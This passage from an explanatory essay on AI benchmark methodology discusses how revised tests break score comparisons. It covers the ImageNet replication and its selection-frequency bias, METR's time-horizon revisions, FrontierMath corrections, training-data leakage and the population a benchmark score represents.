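Han and colleagues tried the method on two sets of real data. One task was to estimate the weekly share of machine learning preprints that dealt with deep learning, which drifted slowly. With only five papers a week for choosing between estimates, the latest week alone gave an average squared error of 0.0067, the adaptive window 0.0024 and a fixed window of 64 weeks 0.0017. The other task was to predict the prices of flats in Dubai, which changed more abruptly. There the adaptive window had an error of 0.071, compared with 0.069 for the best fixed window, which was four months, and 0.091 for a 64-month window. The best fixed window was slightly better than the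 adaptive one in both cases, but its length differed between the tasks and nobody could have known it in advance.

The method estimates a model's current accuracy, so using it to predict next month's accuracy misses any drift in between. It also doesn't account for trends or seasons. If accuracy falls every December, last December's result may be more useful than November's, but the method can't include it without including all the months in between. Thomas and colleagues describe this work as the closest to their own but left the adaptive window out of their comparison of forecasts, so it is unclear whether it would have predicted their monthly scores better than simple exponential smoothing.

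## When an AI test is rebuilt or revised

Comparing scores from different years is harder when the test has changed. Test makers replace or revise tests that have become too easy, contain errors or may have leaked into training data. They often follow the original procedure as closely as they can. But the new cases come from the same population only if that procedure specifies everything that affects which cases are included, and written procedures rarely do. For example, an instruction to collect handwritten digits leaves open whose handwriting to collect.

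### Two historical cases

In an early contest run by NIST, the US standards institute, developers trained programs to read handwriting. Thomas and colleagues recount that Census workers wrote the training data, but high-school students wrote the official test. Some programs made errors on less than 1% of the samples their developers had held back from the training data, but did substantially worse on the official test. The developers could not have detected this problem with the held-back samples, because Census workers had written those too.

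Yann LeCun later divided the NIST data differently to make MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. He put digits from both Census workers and students into the training set and the test set, but no writer appeared in both sets. A program's test score is therefore an average over the two groups. If a program correctly reads 99% of the Census workers' digits and 95% of the students', it will score 97% on an even mixture, which doesn't match its accuracy on either group.

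Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) took far more care to match the original when they built a new test for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, they collected new photographs from Flickr, the website the originals came from, and used only those uploaded in a similar period. They showed each photograph to at least ten paid online workers, who said whether it contained a particular object, such as a goldfish. The share who said yes is the photograph's selection frequency. The workers also judged some of the original photographs. For each kind of object, the researchers then chose ten new photographs whose selection frequencies were distributed like those of the originals, for a total of 10,000.

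Every model did worse on the new photographs, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model on the old test scored 82.9% there and 72.2% on the new photographs. The standard error of this difference is about half a point, so the drop is more than 20 standard errors and chance in the choice of photographs can't explain it.

Recht and colleagues considered two other explanations. Researchers had spent years adjusting their models to do well on the original photographs, which may have inflated the old scores, or the new photographs might be harder. Newer models lost slightly less than older ones, even though their developers had had longer to adjust them, which is evidence against the first explanation. Each additional point on the old test went with 1.1 points on the new one, and the models' ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues therefore thought that the new photographs were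 harder, though they noted that adjustment could still have inflated all the old scores by a similar amount.

They also built two easier sets from the same Flickr photographs.

| How they chose the new photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Only those with at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten highest for each kind of object | 93% | +2.1 points |

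How the photographs were chosen could therefore change the average score by about 14 points, even though all three sets had correct labels. But the original photographs had an average selection frequency of 71% in the same experiment, so the matched set should have been about as easy as the original.

### How random noise made the new photographs harder

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, explained most of this discrepancy. Each photograph's selection frequency came from only about ten workers, so it depended a good deal on chance. New photographs with a high measured frequency often owed it to chance, because the Flickr pool contained many doubtful photographs. This was less likely for the original photographs, since ImageNet's makers had already removed most of the doubtful ones. The effect is a form of regression to the mean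 at the level of single photographs.

Suppose 90% of workers would accept a clear photograph and 50% a doubtful one. The original collection contains 900 clear photographs and 100 doubtful ones, while the new pool contains 100 clear and 900 doubtful. Consider only the photographs that exactly eight of ten workers accepted. A clear photograph gets this result 19.4% of the time and a doubtful one 4.4% of the time.

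| | Clear ones with 8 of 10 | Doubtful ones with 8 of 10 | Their true average frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original collection | 174 | 4 | 89% |
| New pool | 19 | 40 | 63% |

The measured frequency is 80% in both rows, so someone matching photographs by it would think they were equally easy. Asking more workers about each photograph would help, but adding more photographs would not, because each new one would be subject to the same selection. If 32 of 40 workers accept a photograph from the new pool, the chance that it is doubtful is only about 2%.

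Engstrom and colleagues derive a formula for a simplified version of the ImageNet procedure. With n workers per photograph, a share n/(n + k) of the new set has the intended distribution of selection frequencies, and the rest looks like the unfiltered pool. k is larger when the photographs in the pool are more alike. If k is 4, the share with the intended distribution is 71% with ten workers and 91% with forty.

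To check the explanation, the researchers showed old and new photographs together to 40 workers, who could not tell which were which. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old photographs and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas the new set had previously scored slightly higher. Both figures are higher than before, probably because the researchers had screened the workers. They also rebuilt the matched set from the 2019 data using only five workers per photograph. The loss of accuracy grew from about 12 points to about 14, as expected if noise were the cause.

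They then estimated how the models would have done if the true selection frequencies had matched. Reweighting by the new measurements reduced the average gap from 11.7 to 5.7 points. A statistical model that allowed for the noise in those measurements reduced the gap to 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5.

Nobody knows what caused the remaining 3.6-point drop. One possible cause is that some workers accept more photographs than others regardless of what they are shown, which the correction ignores. Standards may also have shifted over the years. The original photographs had to satisfy the workers who built ImageNet and also did well with later workers, while the new ones were judged only by later workers. The rest could come from a real difference in the photographs or from adjusting models to the old test. The correction also weakened the argument against that last explanation. Before the correction,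 models gained 1.1 points on the new test for each point gained on the old one, but afterward they gained 1.01, plus or minus 0.09. The corrected figure still gives no sign that newer models were overfitted more than older ones, but it no longer shows that newer models lose less accuracy on the new test.

### METR's time horizons

In current AI testing, the system often stays the same while the test changes. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, reports a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. METR calculates it by fitting

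chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the length of a task, h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A task of length h has a predicted success rate of one half.

METR first gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised this to 5 hours 20 minutes after METR revised its task suite, removing 15 of the 170 tasks, adding 73 and changing the wording or estimated length of 53 others.

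| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Chance could easily explain the change for Opus 4.5. The old suite had only 14 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, so the confidence interval was wide, from 110 to 1,268 minutes. Adding 17 such tasks narrowed it to between 170 and 729 minutes.

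The change in the trend is harder to judge. Among models released since 2023, the time horizon doubled every 165 days on the old suite and every 131 days on the new one. The new figure lies just inside the old confidence interval, but that interval allows for an entirely different set of tasks, and the new suite kept most of the old tasks. The estimates for both versions of GPT-4 that METR retested fell, but this is weaker evidence than two independent declines would be, because both models attempted the same added tasks and a few unusually hard short ones would lower both estimates. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, because it had no strict rule for selecting them.

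METR had also changed the software that runs the tests. To separate the effect of the software from that of the tasks, it ran five models on the old tasks and three on the new tasks, using both the old and new software each time. On the old tasks, the estimate for Opus 4.5 was 289 minutes with the old software and 270 with the new. Two of the other models did significantly better with the old software, perhaps because of its prompts. On the new tasks, changing the software shifted each model's estimate by at most three minutes, so most of the revision probably came from the tasks and from randomness in the runs.

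In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its calculations that had made the fitted curves too flat. The mistake had inflated the time horizons of the strongest models, and correcting it lowered recent estimates by up to 20% (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). If a model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks, for example, a curve with β = 1 reaches 50% at eight hours, while a slightly flatter curve with β = 0.9 reaches it at 9.3 hours. The drop in METR's estimates was not due to chance, because the models' answers had not changed.

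Comparisons between models remain valid if METR calculated all the estimates the same way. Opus 4.5's time horizon is 2.1 times that of GPT-5 on the old suite and 1.5 times on the new one. Dividing Opus 4.5's new estimate by GPT-5's old one gives 2.3, which matches the ratio on neither suite. The January estimates are also not comparable with later ones unless they are recalculated with the March correction.

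Time horizons near the limit of the suite need particular caution. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning since May 2026 that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the present tasks. If two models score above 16 hours, the suite can't measure how far apart they are.

### Corrected questions and changed set-ups

FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, changed because its makers found errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that a review led to changes in 42% of the problems. In Tier 4, the hardest part, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7. Of the 43 that remain, 31 are unchanged.

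If the errors in all 19 faulty problems had caused right answers to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored at most 62% on the original set and 100% on the corrected one. The real effect was probably smaller, since some errors may not have affected the marking. *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, backlist's summary of Epoch's announcements, reports that scores rose but rankings stayed broadly similar.

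Removing problems also changes a model's score when its answers stay the same. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro once held the record at 13%, or 6 of the 48 unpublished problems. Its lead over the next model was a single problem, which chance could easily explain. If the 7 removed problems were unpublished ones that GPT-5 Pro had failed, its score would now be 6 out of 41, or 15%. Two models can therefore be compared by their scores on the corrected set, but not by an old score and a new one. One could also compare models over time on the 31 unchanged problems, though each problem would count for more than three percentage points.

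A score can also depend on the set-up the model works in. Suppose a tester gives a model the same 200 tasks twice on one day. The model scores 60% with a standard set-up used for every model, and 95% with one that uses its developer's own features for managing context, the material the model can draw on while it works. The 35-point gap is not progress over time, because the model and the tasks are the same, and with 200 tasks it is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

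In this invented example, the 60% is the figure to compare with other models' standard scores. The 95% may be a better guide for someone who will use the model with the developer's features. But if a chart showed the 95% next to an older model's standard score, any gain from the set-up would look like an improvement in the model itself.

### Ways to keep scores comparable

The most direct remedy is to run the old systems on the new test, but this takes time and isn't always possible. A single evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks, and it re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models for the new suite. Of the rest, some were no longer available, others would have needed a lot of new software, and several had never been among the leading models.

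Test makers can avoid some of this work if they keep the systems' answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch found problems with two Tier 4 questions in January 2026. One had only been marked wrongly, so Epoch could mark the old answers again. The other had been stated wrongly, so Epoch had to get new answers to the corrected question, and it reran only the models that had scored above 10%. The weaker models' scores may still be off by one problem.

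Another remedy is to keep some questions in every version of the test. Suppose last year's model got 80% on the old test and this year's model gets 76% on the new one. Both tests include the same 100 questions, and the old model answered 80 of them correctly while the new model answered 84. This suggests that the new model is no worse and that the new test's other questions are harder than the ones they replaced.

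However, 100 shared questions are not enough to be sure. If the new model alone was right on 10 of them and the old model alone on 6, the formula for the crossed design gives a standard error of 4.0 points for the four-point difference, so chance could easily explain it. With 1,000 shared questions and the same percentages, the standard error would be 1.3 points.

Shared questions also become less trustworthy with age, because newer models are more likely to have been trained on them. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. When METR left these out, most models' time horizon estimates changed by less than 10%, but the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

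This looks like leakage, but the evidence is ambiguous. Nearly all the difference came from a few public tasks that require a model to optimise something, such as the speed of a program. Opus 4.6 also did well on other tasks of this kind, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public ones. METR suspects the result mainly shows how much a few tasks can influence an estimate. Settling the question would require new, unpublished tasks of the same kind and difficulty, which again raises the problem of building an equivalent test.

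Keeping questions secret reduces leakage but makes errors harder to find. *SQBench* (2026), which describes a set of 220 office and business tasks, acknowledges that hiding the official tasks keeps outsiders from inspecting the prompts and scoring programs. Secrecy may also have delayed the discovery of FrontierMath's errors. An earlier Epoch AI article, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, reported known uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems and used 10% as a cautious estimate.

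Recht and colleagues describe a cleaner design, in which the makers of a test collect twice as many cases as they need, split them at random, and hide one half for several years. Both halves would come from exactly the same population, so if a model did much better on the published half, the cause would be leakage or its developers' adjustments. Recht and colleagues knew of no such reserve for ImageNet. Creating one would double the cost of collecting cases, and the hidden half would still reflect the population at the time of collection.

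Dating every question is easier if the source already records dates. Recht and colleagues used upload dates to choose new photographs from roughly the same period as the old ones, so that newer designs of cars and mobile phones would not affect the comparison. Dates also let a tester report results by period instead of as one average. But they are not always available, and Thomas and colleagues had to leave two of their 12 data sets out of the monthly analysis because the dates were unreliable or the questions too sparse. Dates also don't show how questions were selected, so they would not have revealed the bias in the new ImageNet set.

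### Stating which population a score represents

These remedies make scores comparable with each other, but comparable scores do not necessarily predict how well a system will do in use. Several papers from 2026 argue, in different ways, that scores predict this only if someone states which population the test cases represent and gives reasons for believing that they represent it.

A benchmark average, like the accuracy of the emergency department's rule, depends on the mix of cases. Suppose half of a benchmark's questions involve short documents and half involve long ones.

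| | Short documents | Long documents | Benchmark average | A user with 90% short | A user with 90% long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 95% | 60% | 77.5% | 91.5% | 63.5% |
| System B | 80% | 75% | 77.5% | 79.5% | 75.5% |

The two systems have the same average, but each is clearly better for one of the users. More questions in the same proportions would only measure the tie more precisely. *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) uses the term "benchmark twins" for cases that have the same benchmark result but call for different decisions. No statistic calculated from that result can distinguish them. Here, separate scores for short and long documents would be enough to choose a system, provided users know the mix of documents they will have.

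*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) lists the usual statistical conditions for interpreting a score. The questions should be a representative sample of some population, the systems being tested should not have influenced or seen them, and there should be enough of them. Test makers can meet the last condition most easily, but having enough questions does not make up for failing the other conditions. *SQBench* uses simplified versions of work in four industries as its tasks, and the paper states that they are not a statistically representative sample of what organisations do.

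The same problem affects claims about AI systems in general. *When Pair Count Is Not the Sample Size* (2026) examines benchmarks that compare every AI agent with every other. Twenty agents form 190 pairs, but there are still only twenty agents, and some may be variants of each other. The paper concludes that such results describe only the agents tested, unless there is a sampling frame or a good reason to treat future agents as interchangeable with them.

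A benchmark may rank systems correctly even if its questions represent no particular population. The ImageNet models, for example, kept nearly the same order on the new photographs although all their scores fell. This is a fair reason to use benchmarks to compare similar systems on similar tasks. It would not apply to systems A and B, however, and it does not support statements such as "this system is right 77.5% of the time". A company that needs an error rate has to know which cases the rate applies to.

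Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) propose in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that this justification be a duty where the results affect people. An employer who uses a program to assess applicants would have to explain why evidence about other people applies to these applicants, in this setting and at this time. As with the bank's loan records, good predictions for people the employer hired aren't necessarily evidence about the kind of applicant the employer used to reject. An employer who couldn't justify the claim would have to narrow the program's use, gather more evidence or withdraw the claim.

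An organisation can often test a system on its own cases more easily than it can establish which population a public benchmark represents. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) describes an invented firm that wants to know how many defects an AI system's research drafts will contain. The firm can't infer this from a good benchmark score, because results for a single system can't show how scores relate to defects in such drafts. It can estimate the number directly from a sample of its own requests. It must choose beforehand which kinds of request to cover, rather than define them afterwards by which drafts turned out well. It also needs a new sample if the supplier changes the system substantially, even if the product keeps its name.
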